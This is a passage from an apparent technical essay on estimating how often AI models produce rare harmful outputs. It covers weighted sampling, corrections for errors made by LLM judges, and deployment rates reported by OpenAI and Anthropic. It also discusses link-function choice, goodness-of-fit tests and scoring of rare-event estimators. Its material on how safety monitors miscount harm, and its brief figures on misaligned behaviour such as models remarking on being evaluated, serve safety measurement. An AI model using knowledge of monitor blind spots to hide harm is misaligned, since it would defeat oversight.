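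For the billion messages, this could mean labelling 1,000 flagged and 100,000 unflagged messages. Each labelled message then represents 1,000 messages if it was flagged and 9,990 if it wasn't. If 200 of the flagged messages and ten of the unflagged ones are harmful, the estimate is 200,000 + 99,900, or 299,900 harmful messages. The estimate doesn't need a calibration curve. If the monitor's scores get worse, it becomes less precise but stays unbiased, apart from labelling errors.

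A harmful item with a tiny chance of selection is a problem because its weight would be huge. Dobi and colleagues add a small constant when they convert scores to weights, so that even items with very low scores could be sampled. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label online comments, reserves a share δ of each round of labels for comments drawn uniformly at random. This limits the variance to about 1/δ times that of uniform sampling, however bad the scores are. If δ is 20%, the variance is at most about five times as large.

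### When the judge is wrong

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that they come from a judge that catches 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, as in the earlier example, and the reported rate is about eleven times the true rate.

Missed harm lowers the estimate, and false alarms raise it. According to a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the two errors cancel when the true rate is (1−q₀)/(2−q₀−q₁), where q₁ is the judge's sensitivity and q₀ is its specificity. For this judge, they cancel at a true rate of about 0.5%, so the judge overstates rates below that and understates rates above it.

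*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a low-compute filter that uses logistic regression to detect harmful prompts. In tests, it caught 94.73% of them and wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless ones. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would be good for this kind of filter. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag 541 in 10,000, and only about one in 570 of those would be harmful.

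The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the equation for the reported rate, p̂, to get the true rate:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.00108 + 0.999 − 1)/(0.999 + 0.8 − 1), or about 1 in 10,000, which is correct. But the numerator is a small difference between two similar numbers, so small errors in the false-positive rate change the result a lot. Estimating the false-positive rate at 0.09% instead of 0.10% more than doubles the corrected rate, and estimating it at 0.11% makes the corrected rate negative.

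Measuring the judge's false-positive rate precisely enough may take more work than not using the judge. The variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* implies that, even with unlimited judge labels, people would have to label about 1.7 million harmless outputs to reduce the standard error to 30% of the true rate. They could reach the same precision by labelling about 110,000 random outputs and counting the harmful ones. With unlimited judge labels, the correction needs fewer human labels than counting only if the false-positive rate is below about θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1)², which is 6 in 100,000 here.

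*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a much smaller set of human labels. It used a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and estimated the judge's false-positive rate at 3.2%, from three errors among 94 dissimilar pairs. Whenever the judge reported a rate below 3.2%, the paper set the corrected estimate to zero. This avoids negative rates, but it makes estimates too high on average when the true rate is near zero, because it raises the negative estimates and leaves the overestimates unchanged.

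*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is small, as it is for a judge that does little better than chance. An alternative, prediction-powered inference, avoids dividing by this number. It starts with the share of harmful outputs in a human-labelled sample, then adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's reported rates on the full data and on that sample. But if the sample contains no harmful outputs, the estimate consists entirely of this adjustment.

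Analysts can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on all of them. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, but the judge wrongly flags 0.12% of its harmless answers, up from 0.10% for the old model. An analyst who uses the old error rates will get a corrected rate of 3.5 in 10,000 and conclude that harm has more than tripled.

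A judge can also miss nearly all defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked AI agents handling customers' transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can't correct such a miss, because a reported rate of zero always gives a corrected rate of zero or less.

Removing false alarms by reviewing the flagged outputs by hand takes much less work than estimating the false-alarm rate. In the example with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would confirm about 7% of the judge's flags, giving a rate of 0.8 in 10,000. This rate excludes the harm that the judge missed, which occurs in about 1 in 50,000 unflagged outputs. Finding that harm still requires labeling unflagged outputs, where harm is rarest.

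### Rates from real traffic

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages for suicidal thoughts or plans, and 0.15% and 0.03% for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These are rates of distress or attachment among users, and don't show how often ChatGPT answered badly. OpenAI estimates that an update reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80%, but gives no absolute rate for them.

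OpenAI gives no intervals for these figures and warns that they "may change materially". It explains in a footnote that for a condition affecting one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the 0.01% figure is simply the share of messages that a classifier flagged, the classifier's false-positive rate can't be much above 0.01%, because that share includes false alarms. But if the false-positive rate were 0.005%, about half of the flagged messages would still be false alarms.

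Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's behaviour more directly to check their forecasts. They sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from two weeks in March 2026 and had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the last answer in each. The sample left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among others. In 20 categories, the rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 answers for remarks about being evaluated to 322 for presenting made-up facts as true.

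Williams and colleagues' error bars cover only chance variation in the sample. For example, they found unsafe help with self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 (about 26 cases), with a standard error of about 0.7 per 100,000. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000, more than a quarter of those cases would be false alarms, and the error bar would not reflect this. They describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect.

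In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude for whether they might distort users' beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. They used Clio, a tool that analyses conversations without showing them to researchers. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, and about 1 in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. The Decoder, a technology news site, estimates that these rates amount to roughly 76,000 and 300,000 conversations a day. Those figures imply about 100 million conversations a day in total, so every 0.01 percentage points of false positives would add about 10,000 a day.

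| Report | Sample | Judge | Stated rates | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT users and messages; sampling method not described | Automated detection, based on definitions that clinicians reviewed | 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users; 0.01% to 0.05% of messages | No intervals; figures may change |
| Williams and colleagues, 2026 | Uniform sample of eligible ChatGPT turns | GPT-5 Thinking | 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 answers | One standard error, for sampling only |
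| Sharma and colleagues, 2026 | 1.5 million Claude conversations | Ratings through Clio | Under 1 in 1,000 for severe reality distortion potential | They measure potential for harm, since they often can't observe its effects |

These rates have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable. In another study, Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. This filtering gives heavy users less weight, so if harm is concentrated among them, the rate per conversation will be lower in the filtered sample than in the full one.

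Sample size also limits what researchers outside the companies can find. Williams and colleagues tested a method that outsiders could use, with 100,000 public WildChat conversations for each of three models. A sample of that size has about a 5% chance of containing no examples of a behaviour whose true rate is 3 in 100,000.

### Which curves developers use

Williams and colleagues estimated their rates by counting, without a logistic curve or a skewed link. Sharma and colleagues likewise describe rating conversations and reporting the shares. OpenAI's 2025 post mentions no calibration curve, but it gives too little detail about the method to rule one out. OpenAI does use logistic models to choose data. Its LASER method, described on its alignment research blog, combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating. As at Pinterest, a poor model used this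 way needn't bias the estimated rate, as long as the analyst knows each conversation's chance of selection and weights the conversation accordingly.

OpenAI has continued to forecast rates by simulating deployment. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour based on OpenAI employees' use of Codex, a coding agent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside monitoring and adversarial audits.

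Williams and colleagues did fit a curve for one of the baselines they compared with their simulations. For each of nine categories of disallowed content, they fitted a straight line to data from three earlier models. The line related the logarithm of the failure rate on difficult prompts to the logarithm of the rate in real use, and they used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate in real use. For help with non-violent crime, the predicted rate was 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4. Earlier models had failed on 8% to 16% of the difficult prompts in that category, while GPT-5.4's failure rate rounded to zero, so the prediction extended the line far beyond the data.

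The predictions from these lines were too low in seven of the nine categories, but the simulations, which used no curve, were also too low in six. The low predictions are therefore weak evidence that fitted curves understate rare harm.

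## How can bias in the tail be detected?

An analyst can detect bias in the low tail only with labelled events from that tail or with estimates of the same probabilities that don't rely on the fitted curve. Overall accuracy scores hardly change when a tiny probability is wrong by a factor of ten, and formal tests of the link function rely mostly on cases where both outcomes are common.

### Average scores hide tenfold errors

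Suppose a test set of 100,000 outputs contains 10,000 that look risky, of which 30% are harmful, and 90,000 that look safe, of which 0.1% are harmful. Model A predicts the correct rate for the risky-looking outputs but predicts 0.01% for the safe-looking ones. Model B predicts the correct rate for the safe-looking outputs but predicts 31% for the risky-looking ones. The table shows how much each model's error adds to the Brier score, the log loss and the binned calibration error. The binned calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates across bins of similar predictions, weighted by bin size.

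| Measure (lower is better) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Added Brier score | 0.0000007 | 0.00001 |
| Binned calibration error | 0.0008 | 0.001 |
| Added log loss | 0.0013 | 0.00002 |

Model A has a better Brier score and calibration error, although it predicts nine harmful outputs in a group that has about 90. If nearly all real traffic looks safe, Model A will understate harm almost tenfold. This error barely affects the Brier score, which squares the absolute difference of only 0.0009. Log loss is more sensitive to it because log loss depends on the ratio of the predicted rate to the true rate. Each harmful output in the safe-looking group adds 9.2 to the total log loss under Model A and 6.9 under Model B.

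An analyst should calculate log loss separately for the low-risk cases and compare the observed and expected numbers of events among them. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression* (Ebrahim, 2026) compares about 30 formal tests and recommends using several of them alongside a plot of predicted against observed rates. For rare harm, the plot needs logarithmic axes because linear axes squeeze every probability below 1% into one corner.

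The routine check for logistic regression, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, sorts the cases by predicted risk into groups, usually ten, and adds up the squared difference between observed and expected events in each group, divided by its variance. It would easily catch Model A's error, but it can miss a logit that overstates the low tail. In *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links*, Ebrahim, Khattab and El-Kotory (2026) used the records of 1,000 burn patients to simulate deaths from a curve like the log-log, with a death rate of 15%. The test rejected the logit in about 1% of datasets or fewer, although it should reject even a correct logit in 5%. If the true curve falls faster than the logit, the low-risk groups contain even fewer surprising deaths than the logit predicts, which makes the fit look unusually good.

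Their corrected version of the test rejected the logit in 19% to 31% of those datasets. But the test needs about one expected event in each group, and there may be too few harmful outputs for that. If 100,000 outputs include ten harmful ones, and most of those are in the riskiest of ten groups, the other nine groups will each have few or none.

### Tests that widen the logit

A more direct test is to check whether another curve from a larger family that includes the logit fits better. The Aranda-Ordaz family, which Tsubota and Beppu used to compare the logit with the cloglog, has one shape parameter, λ, equal to 1 for the logit and 0 for the cloglog. An analyst fixes λ at a series of values, refits the coefficients at each one, and records the highest log-likelihood, which gives a profile likelihood for λ. The values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum form an approximate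 95% interval, and the test rejects the logit if the interval excludes 1.

There is a shortcut that avoids the refitting. The analyst fits a logit, calculates an extra predictor from each fitted probability p, and tests whether adding it improves the fit. For the Aranda-Ordaz family, according to *Asymptotic consistency and order specification for logistic classifier chains in multi-label learning* (2016), the extra predictor is

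w = 1 + log(1−p)/p.

When p is small, w is about −p/2, so it is almost zero for every rare case. One case provides at most w²p(1−p) of information about λ, and this bound is about 150,000 times as large at p = 50% as at p = 1%. A dataset in which every probability is below 1% therefore provides almost no information about λ. This does little harm, because every curve in this family has the same low tail.

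Stukel's family, from 1988, is more useful here because it has separate shape parameters for the upper half of the curve (α₁) and the lower half (α₂). It replaces η in the logistic formula with a function h(η). For η below zero,

h = −(e^(α₂|η|) − 1)/α₂ if α₂ is positive,

h = η if α₂ is zero,

h = log(1 − α₂|η|)/α₂ if α₂ is negative.

A positive α₂ makes the low tail lighter than the logit's, and a negative α₂ makes it a power law, the same as the low tail of a GEV link with ξ = −α₂. *Benchmark Dose Estimation using a Family of Link Functions* (2016) lists Stukel's approximations to the common links, in which α₂ is −0.037 for the cloglog, 0.165 for the probit and 0.62 for the log-log. The cloglog's low tail is therefore again very close to the logit's.

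Ebrahim and colleagues measured how often a version of Stukel's test detects a wrong link in datasets of 1,000 cases, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%:

| True curve | Detected when both outcomes are common | Detected when about 10% of cases are events |
|---|---|---|
| Cloglog | 73% | 6% |
| Log-log | 54% | 33% |
| Probit | 8% | 10% |

Failing to detect a cloglog link causes little error when events are rare, but failing to detect a probit link could be serious, because a logit fitted to common outcomes can overstate the rates in a probit's far tail by a factor of hundreds. The textbook example of a skewed link also provides little evidence about low doses. In data on 481 beetles exposed to a poison, the cloglog fits better than the logit (AIC 368.7 against 376.5), but Ebrahim and colleagues trace the logit's misfit to the two highest doses, where the true curve approaches 100% faster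 than the logit does.

Stukel's test is also sensitive to some data errors. When Ebrahim and colleagues multiplied one predictor value in 1,000 by −4, the original test's false alarm rate rose from 5% to 37%, while the Hosmer–Lemeshow test's stayed near 5%. Wrong labels did no damage in their simulations, but every case had a true probability of at least 14%, so no wrong label was very surprising. A wrong label in the far tail would be more surprising, and the test would also give it more weight. It multiplies the gap between each outcome and its predicted probability by η²/2, so a harmless output that a judge wrongly flags gets a weight of 50 at η = −10 but only 4.5 at η = −3.

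A judge's false alarms can look like a heavy tail. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, the observed rate levels off near 1 in 1,000 however low the true rate falls, and a flexible link will fit that plateau. People should recheck every apparent event in the low tail before anyone tests the link.

### Why ξ is harder to test

An analyst can also calculate a profile likelihood for ξ in the GEV link. The logit isn't in the GEV family, so an interval for ξ that excludes zero is evidence against the cloglog but not directly against the logit. To compare the logit with the GEV link, the analyst needs a measure such as AIC or the deviance on new data.

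The usual theory assumes a smooth log-likelihood, but a GEV link with negative ξ can violate this assumption because it gives a probability of exactly zero below some value of η. With ξ = −0.2, that value is −5. If a harmful output has η = −4.9, a small change in the coefficients can push its η below −5, and the likelihood of the whole dataset drops to zero. A positive ξ causes the same problem at high values of η, where the probability reaches exactly one.

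Roy and Dey (2014), in *Propriety of Posterior Distributions Arising in Categorical and Survival Models*, recommend Bayesian methods for GEV models and work out when a flat prior on the coefficients gives a valid posterior distribution. *Asymptotic posterior normality of the generalized extreme value distribution* (2021) proves that the posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate, but the proof applies to direct measurements of a GEV variable, whereas yes/no outcomes show only which side of a threshold the variable fell on. These results don't favour the GEV link over every rival, but Wang and Dey note that Stukel's models give invalid posteriors under many commonly used flat priors.

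The analyst can also test the logit by simulation. This involves generating many datasets from the fitted logit, fitting both links to each, and counting how often the GEV link improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real data. The test is valid even where the textbook formula fails.

Criteria that penalise extra parameters tend to favour the logit in small samples. In Wang and Dey's simulation, where the true link was a probit, the Bayesian information criterion favoured the logit over the GEV link at 200 and 1,000 cases, and favoured the GEV link only at 5,000. When such a criterion favours the logit, the reason may be only that the dataset is small.

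### How many labels it takes

Chang's formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the rate of harmful outputs after n harmless ones. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3.0. Ruling out a rate above one in a million therefore takes three million harmless outputs. One harmful output raises the limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. A regression may give a much narrower interval for a region with no harmful outputs, but the extra precision comes from the assumed curve.

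Telling two rates apart also depends on the number of events. With 30,000 trials, a rate of 1 in 10,000 gives three expected events and a rate of 3 in 10,000 gives nine. An analyst who chooses the higher rate after seeing seven or more events, and the lower rate otherwise, will be wrong 3% of the time if the lower rate is true and 21% of the time if the higher rate is true. With 100,000 trials, the expected counts are 10 and 30, and a cut-off of 19 events brings both error rates to about 1%.

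The square root of a count varies by about one half, whatever its average. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection, this gives a rough rule:

n ≈ 2.1/(√p₂ − √p₁)².

Telling a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 3 in 10,000 takes about 40,000 labels. In the earlier exercise that fitted curves through 50% and 5%, the logit and cloglog gave 146 and 281 events per million at x = −3. Telling those two rates apart would take about 100,000 labels. For the curves through 1% and 0.1%, which differ by 1%, it would take more than ten billion.

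### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Besides using labels as a check, researchers can estimate tiny probabilities with special sampling methods, and they then need a fair way to score the estimates. Parulekar and Liu proposed one in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026).

Squared error is unsuitable because it penalizes a tenfold overestimate 100 million times as much at 1 in 100,000 as at one in a billion. Squared error on the log scale removes this imbalance but favors estimates that are too low when the true probability is uncertain. Suppose a probability is equally likely to be 1 or 100 in a million. Its expected value is 50.5 in a million, but squared error on the log scale is lowest for an estimate of 10 in a million. A proper score gives the lowest expected penalty when the estimate equals the expected value. The Itakura–Saito loss,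 which Wu and Hilton used in their earlier study of rare tokens, is proper and penalizes the same proportional error equally at every scale, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero.

Parulekar and Liu's Shifted-Power Bregman score keeps these advantages and stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

B = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at p = 0. Multiplying B by q^(α−2) makes the penalty for a given relative error almost the same at every scale. The parameter α sets how heavily overestimates are penalized relative to underestimates. At α = 1.5, the penalty is about 3.0 for both a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate. At α = 2, where the score is nearly the Itakura–Saito loss, the penalty is 1.4 for the overestimate and 6.7 for the underestimate. For thousandfold errors at α = 2, it is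 about 6 for an overestimate and about 990 for an underestimate.

The penalty for an estimate of zero depends on ε, which the evaluator chooses. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used at α = 1.5, the penalty is about 30 if the true rate is 1 in a billion and about 3,400 if it is 1 in 100,000.

They also built an estimator based on multilevel splitting, which multiplies moderate probabilities as the method of Eshra and colleagues does. The task is Wu and Hilton's, estimating how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular token, but the splitting works on the model's internal activations instead of on text:

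1. Record the activations for 65,536 random inputs and fit a heavy-tailed distribution to them.
2. Take 2,000 activations and score each by how close the target token comes to being the model's top choice.
3. Keep the best 40%, and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy in 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution and never fall below the current cut-off.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the target token wins, then multiply the shares that survived.

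With 40% surviving each round, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. Parulekar and Liu tested the method on models with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of input, and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The main competing method was quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), one of Wu and Hilton's methods. The table gives average losses.

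| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | about 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting did better than QLD when errors in both directions were penalized equally, but worse when underestimates were penalized more. QLD mostly overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. In the one-layer model, QLD's loss at α = 2 was around 5 for most kinds of input, which a typical overestimate of about 400-fold would produce.

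The overestimates arise because QLD assumes independence. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs, so that n inputs yield n² combinations. It first rescales the activations to remove correlations, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If a part that strongly favours the target rarely occurs with a remainder that allows the target to be the output, QLD counts combinations that real inputs almost never produce.

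Splitting has a weakness similar to the problem with link functions, because its estimates depend on the tail of the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu tried distributions with different tails on 12 tokens, using the hardest kind of input. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The share fell to 8% with their default heavy-tailed distribution and to zero with a still heavier tail.

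Even the true values in this test were uncertain, because they were estimated from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with a probability of one in a billion would be expected to get about four hits, which gives its estimated probability a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, splitting no longer beat QLD in every model at α = 1.5. The experiments also used random tokens and tiny models, and did not measure harmful behaviour.

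### A worked check

Suppose a developer gives each query a risk score, x, and labels some of the answers. Among the labeled answers, 500 of 1,000 are harmful at x = 0, 100 of 2,000 at x = −1, and 33 of 10,000 at x = −2. Another ten million answers are unlabeled, with one million at x = −3 and nine million at x = −4.

The developer fits a logit, a cloglog and a GEV link by maximum likelihood. The logit predicts 498, 105 and 31 harmful answers at the three labelled scores, and the cloglog predicts 501, 96 and 35. Their deviances relative to a perfect fit are 0.4 and 0.3, far below the 3.84 needed to reject either at the 5% level. The GEV model has three parameters for three groups, so it fits exactly, with an estimated ξ of about −0.02. The profile likelihood gives a 95% interval for ξ from about −0.09 to 0.06.

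The next step is to report the tail under every curve that the data allow, including both ends of that interval.

| Curve | Harmful per million at x = −3 | Harmful per million at x = −4 | Total in the ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 171 | 9.6 | 260 |
| Cloglog | 248 | 18 | 410 |
| GEV, best fit | 183 | 8.5 | 260 |
| GEV, ξ = −0.09 | 35 | 0.03 | 35 |
| GEV, ξ = 0.06 | 516 | 81 | 1,250 |

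The best GEV fit agrees with the logit, but the plausible totals differ by a factor of 35. New labels should go where the fewest are needed to tell the curves apart. By the rough rule, separating the two extreme GEV curves takes about 8,000 labels at x = −3 and about 27,000 at x = −4, while more labels at x = 0 would hardly help.

Suppose the developer labels 50,000 answers at x = −3 and people confirm that 12 are harmful. The extreme curves predicted about 2 and 26, so both are implausible. The logit predicted 9 and the cloglog 12, and telling those two apart would take about 300,000 labels. The estimated rate at x = −3 is now about 240 per million, with a 95% interval from 124 to 419, and the estimate no longer depends on the choice of link function.

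The nine million answers at x = −4 still do. For these, the developer can draw a few hundred queries at random and estimate each one's elicitation probability by importance sampling, which needs far fewer answers than direct sampling. If the average is 200 per million, every curve in the table is too low at x = −4, however well it fits the labelled data. An average of 5 per million would be less conclusive, because a few risky queries that the sample missed could account for most of the harm.
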